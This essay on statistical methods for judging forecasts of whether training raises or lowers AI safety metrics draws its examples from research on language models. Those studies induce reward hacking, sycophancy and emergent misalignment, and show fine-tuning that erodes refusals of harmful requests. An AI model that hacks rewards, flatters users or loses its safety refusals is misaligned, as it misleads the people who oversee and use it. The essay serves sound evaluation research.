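$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{10}\max(k,\,10-k)\binom{10}{k}\frac{1}{2^{10}} \approx 0.62$$

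The advantage of being allowed to reverse the sign shrinks as the number of calls grows. The expected score is 69% with four calls, 59% with 20, and 54% with 100. Reversing the sign also doubles the chance of a high score. Ten coin flips give eight or more hits 5.5% of the time, but 10.9% of the time if the researcher may reverse the sign. A two-sided p-value corrects for this. Alternatively, the researcher can fix the sign on one set of interventions and score the calls on another.

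Choosing the best forecaster after the results are known inflates scores in the same way. Wen and colleagues report a human "ceiling" of 60.0%. They kept the most accurate of the five experts on each of five topics, and used the same 45 pairs to choose the experts and to score them. If each topic had nine pairs and every expert had guessed at random, the best on each topic would have scored 69% on average. The 60.0% is therefore no evidence that even the best experts could predict the results.

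The 75% rate at which an expert agreed with the majority also needs a baseline. Five people guessing by coin toss would each agree with the majority 69% of the time on average, because each person's own vote counts towards it.

### Testing for an even split

Africa and Mani ran a three-phase experiment to test whether outcomes split evenly for consistency training, a family of methods that train a model to give consistent answers, for example by fine-tuning it on the answers it is most confident about. These methods need few or no human labels, and developers often treat them as harmless.

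1. They fine-tuned a model on data chosen to induce one kind of misbehaviour, and measured how often it misbehaved.
2. The model answered new prompts, and a consistency method selected or revised the answers.
3. They fine-tuned the model on those answers and measured the misbehaviour again.

In one case, the first phase produced a version of Llama-3.1-8B that hacked rewards about 76% of the time. The model gave three answers to each of 500 new prompts, and the researchers trained it on its most confident answer to each prompt.

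Training induced four kinds of misbehaviour. Training on risky financial advice produced emergent misalignment, and training on examples of gamed tasks produced reward hacking. The sycophantic models confirmed users' wrong answers to arithmetic problems. The models with spurious correlations learned to rate a restaurant review as positive if it mentioned the ambiance.

Five of the seven consistency methods produce answers to train on. One keeps the most confident answer, one lets a separate model choose among answers generated in different ways, one keeps only answers that stay the same when the format changes, one has the model revise a draft, and one has the model grade its own work. The other two methods use pairs of prompts that are identical except that one includes a misleading cue, such as a user's suggested answer. One trains the model to give the same output with the cue as without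 it, and the other trains it to have the same internal activity.

Africa and Mani ran these methods on seven open models, with five random seeds for all but the two largest. They used a two-sided binomial test to check whether the share of runs in which misbehaviour fell differed from 50%.

| Induced misbehaviour | Runs | Runs in which it fell | Share (%) | Range across methods (%) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
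| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 115 | 72 | 43–95 | $3 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Reward hacking | 175 | 111 | 63 | 37–100 | 0.0005 |
| Spurious correlations | 173 | 86 | 50 | 30–70 | 1.0 |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 43 | 25 | 10–42 | $2 \times 10^{-11}$ |

(These runs add up to 682, although Africa and Mani give the total as 602. Each of the two methods that use misleading cues had 80 runs, but the total of 602 includes only 80 for both together.)

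The 50% here is a hypothesis about the outcomes, not about a forecaster. The results contradict it for three of the four kinds of misbehaviour.

Nobody made a prediction for each run, but Africa and Mani derive a rule that could serve as a forecast for methods that keep the highest-scoring answer. Selecting high-scoring answers should increase misbehaviour if they are misaligned more often than low-scoring ones, and reduce it if they are misaligned less often. But the measured misalignment rates of high-scoring and low-scoring answers mostly differed by less than 10 percentage points. The rule therefore predicted little change, yet some of the changes were large.

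The overall shares also combine methods with very different results. Reward hacking fell in 39 of the 40 runs with the methods that use misleading cues, but in only 72 of the 135 runs (53%) with the five answer-producing methods, which is compatible with an even split. On the two largest models, with 70 billion parameters, those five methods did not reduce reward hacking in any of ten runs. These runs explain why Africa and Mani give both 80% and 74% for two of the methods, each of which reduced reward hacking in 20 of 25 runs on the smaller models and 20 of 27 overall.

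Spurious correlations rose and fell almost equally often, but a rule that takes the training method into account could still score above 50%. They fell in 14 of 20 runs with the method that matches outputs and in 6 of 20 with the one that matches internal activity. Predicting the more common direction for each of the seven methods would have been right in 110 of the 173 runs, or 64%. Some of that accuracy comes from choosing the directions after seeing the results, but coin flips treated the same way would average only 58%. The methods may well have opposite effects that cancel out in the total.

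The p-values are less exact than they look, partly because a run with no change counts as one in which misbehaviour did not fall. If a tenth of the runs showed no change, an ineffective method would produce falls in 45% of runs, not 50%. The usual sign test avoids this by leaving out ties. In a separate check on 75 emergent misalignment runs, misbehaviour fell in 96–99%, depending on how strictly the researchers defined it. Africa and Mani do not explain why this is so much higher than 72%.

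### Counting studies by direction

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they combine trials that report results in different ways. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, has a handbook for this work. Its chapter *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024) describes how to count studies by direction of effect. Reviewers classify each result as a benefit or a harm, whatever its size or statistical significance, and test whether the share of benefits differs from 50%.

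Their worked example is an invented review of midwife-led care in which 15 trials report 32 measures of satisfaction. The reviewers choose one measure per trial by rules they set in advance. They find that 10 of 12 trials (83%) favour midwife-led care, with a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 95% and a p-value of 0.039. openMetaAnalysis' *Vote Counting with the Binomial Test and Wilson Confidence Interval Calculator* reproduces this result.

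McKenzie and Brennan recommend the method only when reviewers can't combine the sizes of the effects. It counts only directions, so it gives a small trial as much weight as a large one. Africa and Mani had the effect sizes. Where effects vary as widely as theirs, McKenzie and Brennan suggest a prediction interval, the range in which the effect of one further study would probably lie. Such an interval would suit, for example, the best answer-producing method's effect on reward hacking in the smaller models, which was a mean fall of 28 points with a standard deviation of 29.

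They also require each study, or other independent unit, to contribute only one result. The runs that Africa and Mani counted don't meet this condition. All seven methods started from the same first-phase models, 27 for each kind of misbehaviour, so up to seven runs share one starting measurement and its error. The true p-values are probably larger than the published ones.

McKenzie and Brennan reject the common alternative of counting the studies with a statistically significant benefit. If two trials find the same effect but only the larger one reaches significance, they are counted as one success and one failure. Adding more studies can even make this method less likely to detect a real effect, unless the studies are large and the effect is at least moderate. Counting unclear changes in a safety metric as evidence against a rise is the same mistake.

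Nikolakopoulos (2021) argues in *Misuse of the sign test in narrative synthesis of evidence* that the sign test is unsuitable for this purpose because the binomial distribution does not describe how such data arise, which can distort both the test and the estimated share. The objection is strongest when the effects are real, because a large trial is then more likely than a small one to find the true direction, so the trials do not share a single probability of showing a benefit. If the intervention has no effect in any trial and the errors are symmetric, each trial has an even chance of showing a benefit, regardless of its size.

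"No effect in any trial" is a stronger assumption than "no effect on average", though. If an intervention raises a metric by 1 point in nine of ten runs and lowers it by 9 points in the other, the average change is zero, but the metric rises in 90% of runs. Africa and Mani's data contain a milder case. When a separate model chose among differently generated answers, sycophancy fell by 1.7 points on average in the smaller models, but it fell in only 42% of runs.

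### Regression to the mean

Africa and Mani excluded runs in which the first phase had failed to induce misbehaviour. This is sensible, since those runs would have little misbehaviour to reduce, but it can make 50% the wrong baseline. They don't discuss this problem. An invented example shows how it can arise.

Suppose 100 first-phase models all misbehave at the same true rate, and further training doesn't change that rate. Their measured rates differ only because of noise. A researcher keeps the 50 models with the highest measured rates, trains them further and measures them again. Half of the new measurements will land below the cut-off, so they all look like falls. The other half will land above it, and each of those is as likely to be lower than the model's first measurement as higher. Misbehaviour therefore appears to fall in $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{4}$, or 75%, of the runs because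 of regression to the mean.

If the researcher keeps a share $s$ of the models, the expected share of falls is

$$(1-s) + \frac{s}{2} = 1 - \frac{s}{2}$$

This is the extreme case, because real differences between the models would make the effect smaller. It can still give a rough upper limit for Africa and Mani's results. They don't report how many runs they excluded, but their results include 482 of the 500 planned runs of the answer-producing methods on smaller models, including 110 of 125 for emergent misalignment. Even if every missing run had been excluded for a low first score, the baseline would rise only to about 52% overall and 56% for emergent misalignment, well below the 72% they found. This bias produces falls, so it can't explain why sycophancy rose.

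The bias could have been much worse for a fifth kind of behaviour that Africa and Mani planned to study, in which a model picks up a preference from subtle patterns in its training data. Fewer than 20% of the 25 first-phase runs produced a measurable preference, and Africa and Mani dropped the whole experiment. If those few successes had been luck and they had kept only those runs, the preference would have seemed to weaken in more than 90% of the later runs.

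Regression to the mean can also help a forecaster who sees the scores from before training. In the example with 100 identical models, predicting a fall for those with high scores and a rise for those with low scores would be right 75% of the time, even though the training has no effect and half of all the changes are rises. To remedy this, the researcher can measure the models twice before training, using the first set of scores to choose the models or to show to the forecaster, and the second as the starting point for measuring the change. The second measurement takes more test prompts but no extra training.

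## Unequal outcomes and the majority-direction baseline

If most interventions move a metric the same way, a forecaster can score well above 50% without knowing anything about any particular intervention. Always naming the more common direction gives a hit rate of

$$\max(r,\ 1-r)$$

where $r$ is again the base rate. This is the majority-direction baseline. In the running example, where 80 of 100 interventions raised the metric, it is 80%.

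Two forecasters in that example, Ada and Ben, each scored 75%. Ada was right on 70 of her 85 "rise" calls and 5 of her 15 "fall" calls. Ben was right on all 55 of his "rise" calls and 20 of his 45 "fall" calls. Ben clearly knows something about which interventions lower the metric, but Ada may not.

### Chance agreement

Ada's calls don't look like coin flips, since 85% of them are "rise". It makes more sense to compare her with someone who says "rise" equally often but chooses the occasions at random. If $q$ is the share of "rise" calls, that person's expected hit rate is

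$$rq + (1-r)(1-q)$$

This is the chance agreement, which for Ada is $0.80 \times 0.85 + 0.20 \times 0.15$, or 71%. She beats a coin by 25 points, but 21 of those come from how often she says "rise" and only 4 from when she says it. Ben's chance agreement is 53%, and he beats it by 22 points.

The formula can also be written as $(1-r) + (2r-1)q$, so when rises are the majority, a guesser does better the more often they say "rise". With a base rate of 80%, ten more "rise" calls in every hundred add six percentage points. A guesser who says "rise" at random 80% of the time, to match the base rate, gets 68%, while one who says it every time gets 80%, the highest expected score for guessing. Chance agreement therefore never exceeds the majority-direction baseline.

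### Kappa and balanced accuracy

The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to measure how far two people who sort the same cases agree beyond chance. With forecasts, one of the two "people" is the set of measured outcomes:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{hit rate} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

For Ada this is $(0.75 - 0.71)/(1 - 0.71)$, or about 0.14, so her agreement is about 14% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

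Balanced accuracy is the average of the hit rate for rises and the hit rate for falls. Ada correctly predicted 70 of 80 rises (87.5%) and 5 of 20 falls (25%), so her balanced accuracy is about 56%. This measures how well she tells rises from falls, with both counting equally even if one is rare.

| | Ada | Ben | Always "rise" | Coin (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate (%) | 75 | 75 | 80 | 50 |
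| Chance agreement (%) | 71 | 53 | 80 | 50 |
| Kappa | 0.14 | 0.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy (%) | 56 | 84 | 50 | 50 |

On both measures, always giving the same answer scores no better than flipping a coin. Chen and colleagues include balanced accuracy among their metrics. Only 22% of their test cases count as "yes", so someone who always answers "no" would be right 78% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of 50%.

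Kappa depends on the base rate even when the forecaster's ability stays the same. If rises and falls were equally common and Ben still correctly predicted 69% of the rises and all of the falls, his kappa would be 0.69 instead of 0.47. Kappas from two sets of questions with different base rates are therefore hard to compare.

Balanced accuracy would stay at 84%, but the measure can be imprecise when one direction is rare. The example has only 20 falls, so each fall counts for 2.5 points of Ada's balanced accuracy, compared with 0.6 points for each rise. Her balanced accuracy of 56% has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is little more than one standard error above 50%.

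### How an informed forecaster can lose to a constant answer

Whenever Ben says "rise", he agrees with the person who always says "rise". Their scores can differ only on his 45 "fall" calls, of which 20 were right and 25 wrong. In general,

$$\text{hit rate} - r = \frac{\text{correct "fall" calls} - \text{wrong "fall" calls}}{\text{all calls}}$$

A forecaster therefore beats the constant answer only if more than half of their "fall" calls are right. Ben is right on 44% of his. That is more than double the 20% of interventions that lower the metric, but a rise is still more likely when he says "fall".

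Always predicting "rise" gets the direction right more often than following Ben's predictions. But his predictions are more useful for finding interventions that lower the metric, because his 45 "fall" predictions include all 20 interventions that lowered it.

### The Henriksson-Merton test

Economists faced the same problem when evaluating investment managers. In *On Market Timing and Investment Performance. II*, Henriksson and Merton (1981) considered a forecaster who predicts whether the stock market will return more than riskless securities, but not by how much. In their analogy, a forecaster who always predicts that stocks will do better is a stopped clock. If stocks usually do better, this forecaster is right more than half the time, and a binomial test against 50% will indicate skill.

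Their alternative uses the forecaster's hit rates in the two kinds of market. For direction calls, these are the share of falls called correctly, $a_{\text{fall}}$, and the share of rises called correctly, $a_{\text{rise}}$. The null hypothesis is

$$a_{\text{fall}} + a_{\text{rise}} = 1$$

which is the same as a balanced accuracy of 50%. Someone who always says "rise" catches every rise and no falls, so their sum is exactly 1 whatever the base rate. Ada's sum is 1.125.

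To test whether that could be luck, Henriksson and Merton take the number of falls and the number of "fall" calls as given. If Ada's calls are unrelated to the outcomes, her 15 "fall" calls are like 15 tickets drawn blindly from a box of 100, of which 20 are marked "fall". The chance of drawing exactly $k$ marked tickets is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{20}{k}\binom{80}{15-k}}{\binom{100}{15}}$$

A blind draw finds 3 falls on average, and Ada found 5. The chance of a blind draw finding 5 or more is about 0.15, which is her p-value. Against a coin flip, her same 75 hits had a p-value of about 3 in ten million. Ben found all 20 falls with 45 calls, and his p-value against a blind draw is about 6 in a billion.

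A forecaster can also show insight with a hit rate below 50%. Suppose a third person calls "fall" 75 times, catching all 20 falls but mislabeling 55 of the rises. They are right only 45% of the time, but 75 "fall" calls made at random would catch all 20 falls with a probability of only about 0.0015. Henriksson and Merton accept the binomial test against 50% only if there is strong reason to believe that the forecaster is equally good at both directions. Otherwise, a small p-value may reflect only an uneven base rate.

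They also prefer a one-sided test, arguing that someone skilled enough to produce useful forecasts would surely notice if those forecasts were consistently backwards. That is reasonable for an investor with a long record but less convincing for a researcher who has never seen the results of earlier forecasts, and it doesn't apply to a probe whose sign is arbitrary. A two-sided test is safer in the last two cases.

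### The Pesaran-Timmermann test

Pesaran and Timmermann (1992), in *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance*, start from the hit rate itself and compare it with chance agreement. If $h$ is the hit rate, $c$ the chance agreement and $n$ the number of calls, their statistic is

$$PT = \frac{h - c}{\sqrt{V_h - V_c}}$$

where

$$V_h = \frac{c(1-c)}{n}$$

$$V_c = \frac{(2r-1)^2\,q(1-q) + (2q-1)^2\,r(1-r)}{n} + \frac{4\,r\,q\,(1-r)(1-q)}{n^2}$$

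$V_h$ is the variance that the hit rate would have if each call had probability $c$ of being right. $V_c$ is the variance of the chance agreement, which is estimated from the same 100 cases. The formula subtracts $V_c$ because part of the random variation in the hit rate also appears in the chance agreement and cancels out of the difference.

For Ada, the steps are as follows.

1. The difference $h - c$ is $0.75 - 0.71 = 0.04$.
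2. $V_h$ is $0.71 \times 0.29 / 100 = 0.002059$.
3. $V_c$ is $(0.36 \times 0.1275 + 0.49 \times 0.16)/100 + 0.0816/10{,}000 = 0.001251$.
4. The square root of $0.002059 - 0.001251$ is about 0.0284, so $PT \approx 1.41$.

If calls and outcomes are unrelated, the statistic follows the standard bell curve in a large sample, so a value of 1.41 has a one-sided p-value of about 0.08. Ben's statistic is 5.6.

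Ada's 0.08 differs from the 0.15 of the Henriksson-Merton test mainly because 0.08 comes from a continuous bell curve, while the number of correct "fall" calls is always a whole number. Starting the curve's tail at 4.5 correct calls instead of 5, the usual correction, also gives 0.15. Henriksson and Merton warn that the bell curve is a poor approximation when rises greatly outnumber falls or one kind of call greatly outnumbers the other. Both are true here, so 0.15 is the safer figure. With either figure, Ada has not shown that her calls are related to the outcomes.

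The statistic in Pesaran and Timmermann's test is undefined if all the predictions, or all the outcomes, go in the same direction, as Real Statistics' *Pesaran-Timmermann Test* points out. For a forecaster who always predicts "rise", the numerator and denominator are both zero. The test can therefore show whether a forecaster's predictions carry information, but it cannot score a forecaster who always predicts the same direction.

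The Henriksson-Merton calculation is the one-sided form of Fisher's exact test, a standard test of whether two yes-or-no classifications are related. *A simple method for joint evaluation of skill in directional forecasts* (2024) lists Fisher's test, the chi-squared test and the Pesaran-Timmermann test as the conventional tests of directional accuracy. Some economists report both a hit rate and a Pesaran-Timmermann statistic, as in *Variable Selection in High Dimensional Linear Regressions with Parameter Instability* (2023).

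Pesaran and Timmermann's method also works with more than two outcomes. They applied it to French manufacturers' survey answers about demand, which have three categories. With three categories, however, calls can be related to the outcomes even when they are right no more often than chance. Suppose rises, falls and "no clear change" are equally common, and a forecaster identifies every rise but calls every fall "no clear change" and every "no clear change" a fall. One third of the calls are right, as expected by chance, yet anyone who knew about the swap could work out every outcome from the calls. The Pesaran-Timmermann test would miss this relationship, which a chi-squared test would detect.

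### A share-price model that scored 80%

In *When Directional Accuracy Lies*, Cheung (2026) compares a high directional score with the base rate. Cheung had fine-tuned TimesFM, Google's general-purpose model for forecasting series of numbers, on share prices. An early version seemed to predict the direction of prices correctly about 80% of the time. Later versions, with a separate model for each industry, dropped toward 50%, which at first looked like a step backwards.

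Cheung instead became suspicious of the 80%. The exact figure was 77.8%, from only about 45 test windows, or roughly 35 hits. Someone flipping a coin would do that well about once in 8,000 attempts. But prices had mostly been rising. Cheung trained a new model in the same way, on data from 2014 onwards, and tested it on many more companies over 2024–2026. Over periods of 128 trading days, about six months, "always up" was right 70.4% of the time and the model 62.6%. If each window independently had a 70.4% chance of rising, "always up" would score at least 35 out of 45 about 18% of the time. (Share prices tend to move together, so the true chance is probably higher.)

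The model's 62.6% hit rate would still have looked good compared with 50%. At three shorter horizons, the model was right 53% to 56% of the time, and always predicting "up" did 10 to 12.5 points better.

Cheung then tested several versions in three successive periods between 2020 and 2026. The main results are for companies that the model had not seen in training. For companies in the S&P 500, the version trained on all industries together scored between 1.7 points below "always up" and 1.9 points above it. For those in the NASDAQ-100, its score ranged from 8.1 points below to 6.1 above. Every uncertainty interval included zero. The six-month results rest on especially little evidence, because in each test period there were at most 20 cases where only one of the model and "always up" was right.

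Cheung concludes from these results that the model has no directional skill over the base rate. This is right if "skill" means being correct more often than "always up", and it is a good reason not to use the model for picking a direction. But the comparison cannot show that the model's predictions are unrelated to price movements. Ben is also correct less often than a constant answer, yet his predictions are clearly informative. Cheung lists balanced accuracy among the metrics but reports no values for it, so it is still unclear whether the model's predictions are informative too.

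### Is the majority rule a fair rival?

One objection to the majority-direction baseline is that it relies on hindsight. Nobody knows before training that 80 of the 100 interventions will raise the metric. If most had lowered it, the baseline would have been "always fall". Choosing the direction afterwards also inflates the baseline in small sets, just as choosing a probe's sign afterwards inflates its score. With ten coin-flip outcomes, the baseline averages 62% by chance alone, which is enough to beat a forecaster who scores 60%.

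On the other hand, the direction is often easy to guess. An investor in 2020 could expect share prices to rise over most six-month periods without any special knowledge, and someone fine-tuning a model on harmful advice can expect it to become more harmful. A forecaster who claims insight into individual interventions should be able to improve on what everyone already expects. If always predicting the same direction would have been right more often than the forecasts, people who used the forecasts to choose a direction would have done better without them.

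An evaluator can respect both points by estimating the base rate from earlier runs and fixing the constant answer before the new results arrive. This takes little data when the outcomes are lopsided. Suppose 80% of interventions raise the metric. Someone who copies the direction of a single earlier run will be right 68% of the time on average. Following the majority of five earlier runs gives 77%, and following the majority of fifteen gives almost 80%. If the share is 55%, following the majority of five earlier runs gives only 51%, but even knowing the majority direction for certain would give only 55%.

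The earlier runs have to resemble the new ones, though. In Africa and Mani's experiments with consistency training, emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs and sycophancy in only 25%. Someone who predicted that sycophancy would fall, based on the emergent misalignment runs, would have been wrong in 75% of runs.

Hindsight can make a majority-direction baseline more accurate even when the direction seems obvious in advance. Cheung used the two indexes' current members rather than their members at the time. A company whose shares collapsed in 2021 has probably dropped out of its index. As Cheung acknowledges, this raises the share of upward movements, so "always up" was more accurate in the test than it would have been for an investor at the time.

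### How the choice of questions sets the base rate

The base rate also depends on the choice of interventions and measurements. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a set of selected questions 20% of the time after training on insecure code, compared with 0% before. Training on number sequences with bad associations, such as 666, also produced some misalignment, although the effect depended more on the format of the question. If a forecasting set included only these two of the paper's datasets, predicting a rise in misalignment would be right every time.

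They also trained models on secure code, on insecure code that the user had requested for a good reason, and on examples of complying with harmful requests. None of these produced misalignment on the main questions. Including these models lowers the base rate from 100% to 40%. But the model trained to comply with harmful requests accepted such requests much more often than the insecure-code model did, so a different metric would give a different base rate. "Fall" could not have been right on the main questions, because the original GPT-4o scored 0%.

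The test questions can have an even stronger effect. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) used 50 pairs of answers, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer, to measure whether fine-tuning had made the misaligned answer relatively more likely. Across three misaligned models, it had done so in 149 of 150 comparisons. A rise was likely from the start because the pairs were curated from the outputs of one of those models. The models really were misaligned, giving misaligned answers 27–35% of the time when they responded freely. But a forecaster who predicted a rise in every comparison would score 99% and deserve little credit.

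Selection can also lower the score of the obvious answer. Suppose someone who prefers surprising results compiles a forecasting test from the running example. They include all 20 falls but only 8 of the 80 rises, chosen at random. "Always rise" now scores 29%. Ada and Ben, who were tied at 75%, now score about 43% and 91% on average, although their forecasting ability hasn't changed.

Their balanced accuracies stay at 56% and 84% on average because this selection depends only on direction. Whether a real result is surprising usually depends on more than its direction. A set of results that contradicted researchers' expectations contains the cases where the usual clues were misleading. Well-informed people can therefore do badly on both the rises and the falls in such a set, so a balanced accuracy below 50% would not prove that they generally lack insight.

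Emergent misalignment is one of the few surprising results for which someone asked researchers beforehand what they expected. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, one of Betley's co-authors, recalls a "little survey" in which people who did not know the result did not expect it. By his account in *On Emergent Misalignment*, a commentary written soon after the discovery, the researchers surveyed judged how surprising each result would be in a long list of possible results that included the real ones. They found the real ones highly surprising, especially the model's praise of Hitler and its hostility to humans.

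Mixing real results with invented ones was a good precaution because it kept people from guessing which results had prompted the survey. After publication, several people said the effect was obvious, which would be hard to dispute without the survey. One commentator had predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would affect others unpredictably. This was sensible but didn't specify a direction, so it can't be scored as a direction call.

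The survey doesn't provide a hit rate either, since the researchers rated surprise instead of predicting a rise or fall. It suggests that experts would have done badly on a question about this result in early 2025, but it is weak evidence of how they would do on ordinary fine-tuning runs, most of which never appear in papers.

A designer can avoid an uneven base rate by keeping equal numbers of rises and falls. In the running example, this means dropping 60 of the 80 rises at random. Every constant answer then scores 50%, and Ada's expected hit rate is 56%, the same as her balanced accuracy on the full set. When all the results are available, computing balanced accuracy directly is better because it uses all 100 cases instead of 40.

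Scores from a balanced set can also mislead someone who wants to act on a forecast. Ada's "fall" calls are right about 67% of the time there, so a developer might take one to mean that an intervention will probably make the model safer. Among the original 100 interventions, however, the metric fell after only 33% of her "fall" calls and rose after the rest.

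## The change that any training causes

Training on almost anything moves a safety metric, often in the same direction, so base rates are often lopsided. Suppose someone correctly predicts that fine-tuning a chatbot on legal questions will make it refuse fewer harmful requests. If fine-tuning on recipes or arithmetic would have had the same effect, the forecaster could have made that prediction knowing only that the model would be trained, without any insight into legal questions.

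Placebo training omits the ingredient under test, and researchers run it to see what training alone does to the metric. If the metric falls in 70% of placebo runs, always predicting "fall" should be right about 70% of the time, even for treatments whose ingredient does nothing. A forecaster who claims to understand the ingredient therefore has to be right more often than that.

### Metrics near a limit

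A share can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a metric that starts near one end has little room to move in that direction. Suppose training is equally likely to triple the odds of a sycophantic answer or to cut them to a third. A model that starts at 50% ends at 75% or 25%, a change of 25 points either way. A model that starts at 2% ends at about 5.8% or 0.7%, so the rise is 3.8 points and the fall only 1.3. Rises and falls are still equally common for this model, but a scorer who ignores changes of less than 2 points will record only the rises.

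Africa and Mani found an extreme case when they tested their models on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of forbidden requests on which a higher score means more harmful compliance. The average score was 0.003 before consistency training, almost at the minimum of zero, and 0.113 afterwards. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs, so always predicting an increase would have been right 99% of the time.

The scores started near zero and had little room to fall, which explains why so few did. That doesn't explain why they moved, since a model that training left unchanged would have stayed near zero. Only placebo runs on the same benchmark could show how much of the rise came from the consistency methods and how much from further training of any kind.

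Two measures can also seem to agree because one of them moves in the same direction in almost every run. An appendix to the paper treats a higher StrongREJECT score as safer, contrary to the main text. As evidence that the two measures agree, it reports that 46.5% of runs both reduced the induced misbehaviour and raised the score, while only 0.4% increased the misbehaviour and lowered the score. But about 47% of these runs reduced the misbehaviour and 99% raised the score, so about 46.5% would do both even if the two changes were unrelated. The weak correlation (−0.23) that Africa and Mani report between the sizes of the two changes is better evidence of a link.

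A metric's starting value doesn't determine by itself whether training will raise or lower it. In these experiments, reward hacking started at 76% on average and sycophancy at 78%, so both had much more room to fall than to rise. Reward hacking usually fell, but sycophancy usually rose.

### Harmless data and refusals

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning tends to make them refuse less often, even when the new examples are harmless. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence of this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two chat models for one epoch on widely used instruction data, and gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each reply from 1 to 5, and the metric was the share of replies rated 5.

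| Model | Training data | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | 0 | 18.8 |

The rate rose in all five cases, by far more than noise could explain. But for Llama-2 a fall was practically impossible, because 0.3% of 330 replies is only one reply. The three Llama-2 cases show that harmless data can make a model less safe, but they are poor evidence about how often it would make a model safer.

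In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) tested models whose refusal rates had room to rise or fall. The paper introduces SafeTune, a software library for measuring and repairing the loss of refusals. They fine-tuned four open models on up to five kinds of harmless data each, for a total of 16 combinations of model and data, and averaged the refusal rate over seven benchmarks of harmful requests. The table gives each model's original refusal rate and the change in percentage points after training.

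| Model | Original rate (%) | Mathematics | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3 | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1 | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1 | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5 | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Refusals fell in 15 combinations and stayed the same in one. Someone who predicted a fall every time, without looking at the data or the model, would have been wrong only about the tie.

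Seth and colleagues conclude that the domain alone doesn't predict the drift, and that developers should measure every fine-tuned model. This is clearly right about its size, since training on code cost one model 64.5 points and another 0.3. The domain isn't useless, though. Mathematics did little damage to any of the four models, while general instructions cost each of them at least 26 points. As for direction, the domain had almost nothing left to predict, because nearly every combination went the same way. (They trained each combination with only one seed, so the smallest changes might have the opposite sign in another run.)

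The pattern has exceptions. GPT-4o-mini became less harmful when Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned it on general-purpose data. In *SAFE-DRIFT* (2026), a study of how to choose training data that does less damage to behaviour outside the target task, fine-tuning worsened that behaviour in three settings but improved it in a fourth.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the 14, or half, had a lower rate of safety violations. The direction of the difference often depended on the model family. UltraMedical models had fewer violations than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models had more.

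Published medical models have probably gone through more varied training than one pass over a harmless dataset, so this result doesn't contradict the SafeTune table. But it is a good reason not to assume that refusals will fall 15 times out of 16 under other conditions, so a placebo rate has to come from training that resembles the treatment.

### Training on a model's own answers

Many training methods have the model write answers to new prompts and then fine-tune it on some of those answers. This can change its behaviour even if nobody selects the better answers, because the answers cover a narrower range of styles than the model could have produced.

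Africa and Mani tested this with greedy self-training. The model wrote one answer to each prompt, always choosing the most probable next piece of text, and they fine-tuned it on these answers as in their other runs. They kept every answer and did not score or compare them. They used four models with five seeds each, or 20 runs for each kind of misbehaviour. The fairest comparison is with the five consistency methods that also produce answers to train on, using their results on the smaller models.

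| Induced misbehaviour | Fell, greedy self-training (%) | Fell, consistency methods (%) | Mean change, greedy (points) | Mean change, consistency (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 70 | 58 | −7.1 | −9.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 80 | 61 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Spurious correlations | 40 | 46 | +1.2 | −0.3 |
| Sycophancy | 30 | 24 | −0.7 | +4.2 |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment fell at least as often without selection for consistency as with it. Africa and Mani therefore attribute most of these falls to the change in the text the model learns from. They suggest that reward hacking is easily disrupted because it takes many forms, whereas sycophantic replies follow a rigid template of validation and praise. They describe the full causal explanation as an open question.

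For sycophancy, they argue that selection does matter, partly because greedy self-training had no significant effect on it (p = 0.12). The directions of the changes don't support this argument. Sycophancy fell in 6 of 20 greedy self-training runs (30%), which is close to the 24% for the consistency methods. That result also has the same p-value as the 14 of 20 for reward hacking, because both counts are four away from half.

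The sizes of the changes are better evidence than their directions. On average, sycophancy barely changed after greedy self-training, the placebo, but rose by 4.2 points after the consistency methods. In matched runs, the method that keeps only answers that stay the same when the format changes raised sycophancy by 7.2 points more than the placebo did (p = 0.042). No other method showed a significant increase over the placebo. Part of a training method can therefore make a change larger without making its direction more predictable.

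### Comparing two rates

Suppose a researcher claims that a new training method reduces deception, because deception fell in 75 of 100 treated runs. Against an even split, that would be very strong evidence. But deception also fell in 70 of 100 placebo runs, so the relevant difference is 5 points rather than 25. Its standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{100} + \frac{0.70 \times 0.30}{100}} \approx 0.063$$

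or 6.3 points. The difference is only 0.8 standard errors, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.21. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +17 points, so the method may do nothing, or it may help quite a lot. To reach the customary 0.05, the treated runs would have needed about 81 falls.

The calculation includes uncertainty in both groups. Testing the 75 falls against a fixed rate of 70% would ignore the uncertainty in the placebo rate and make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

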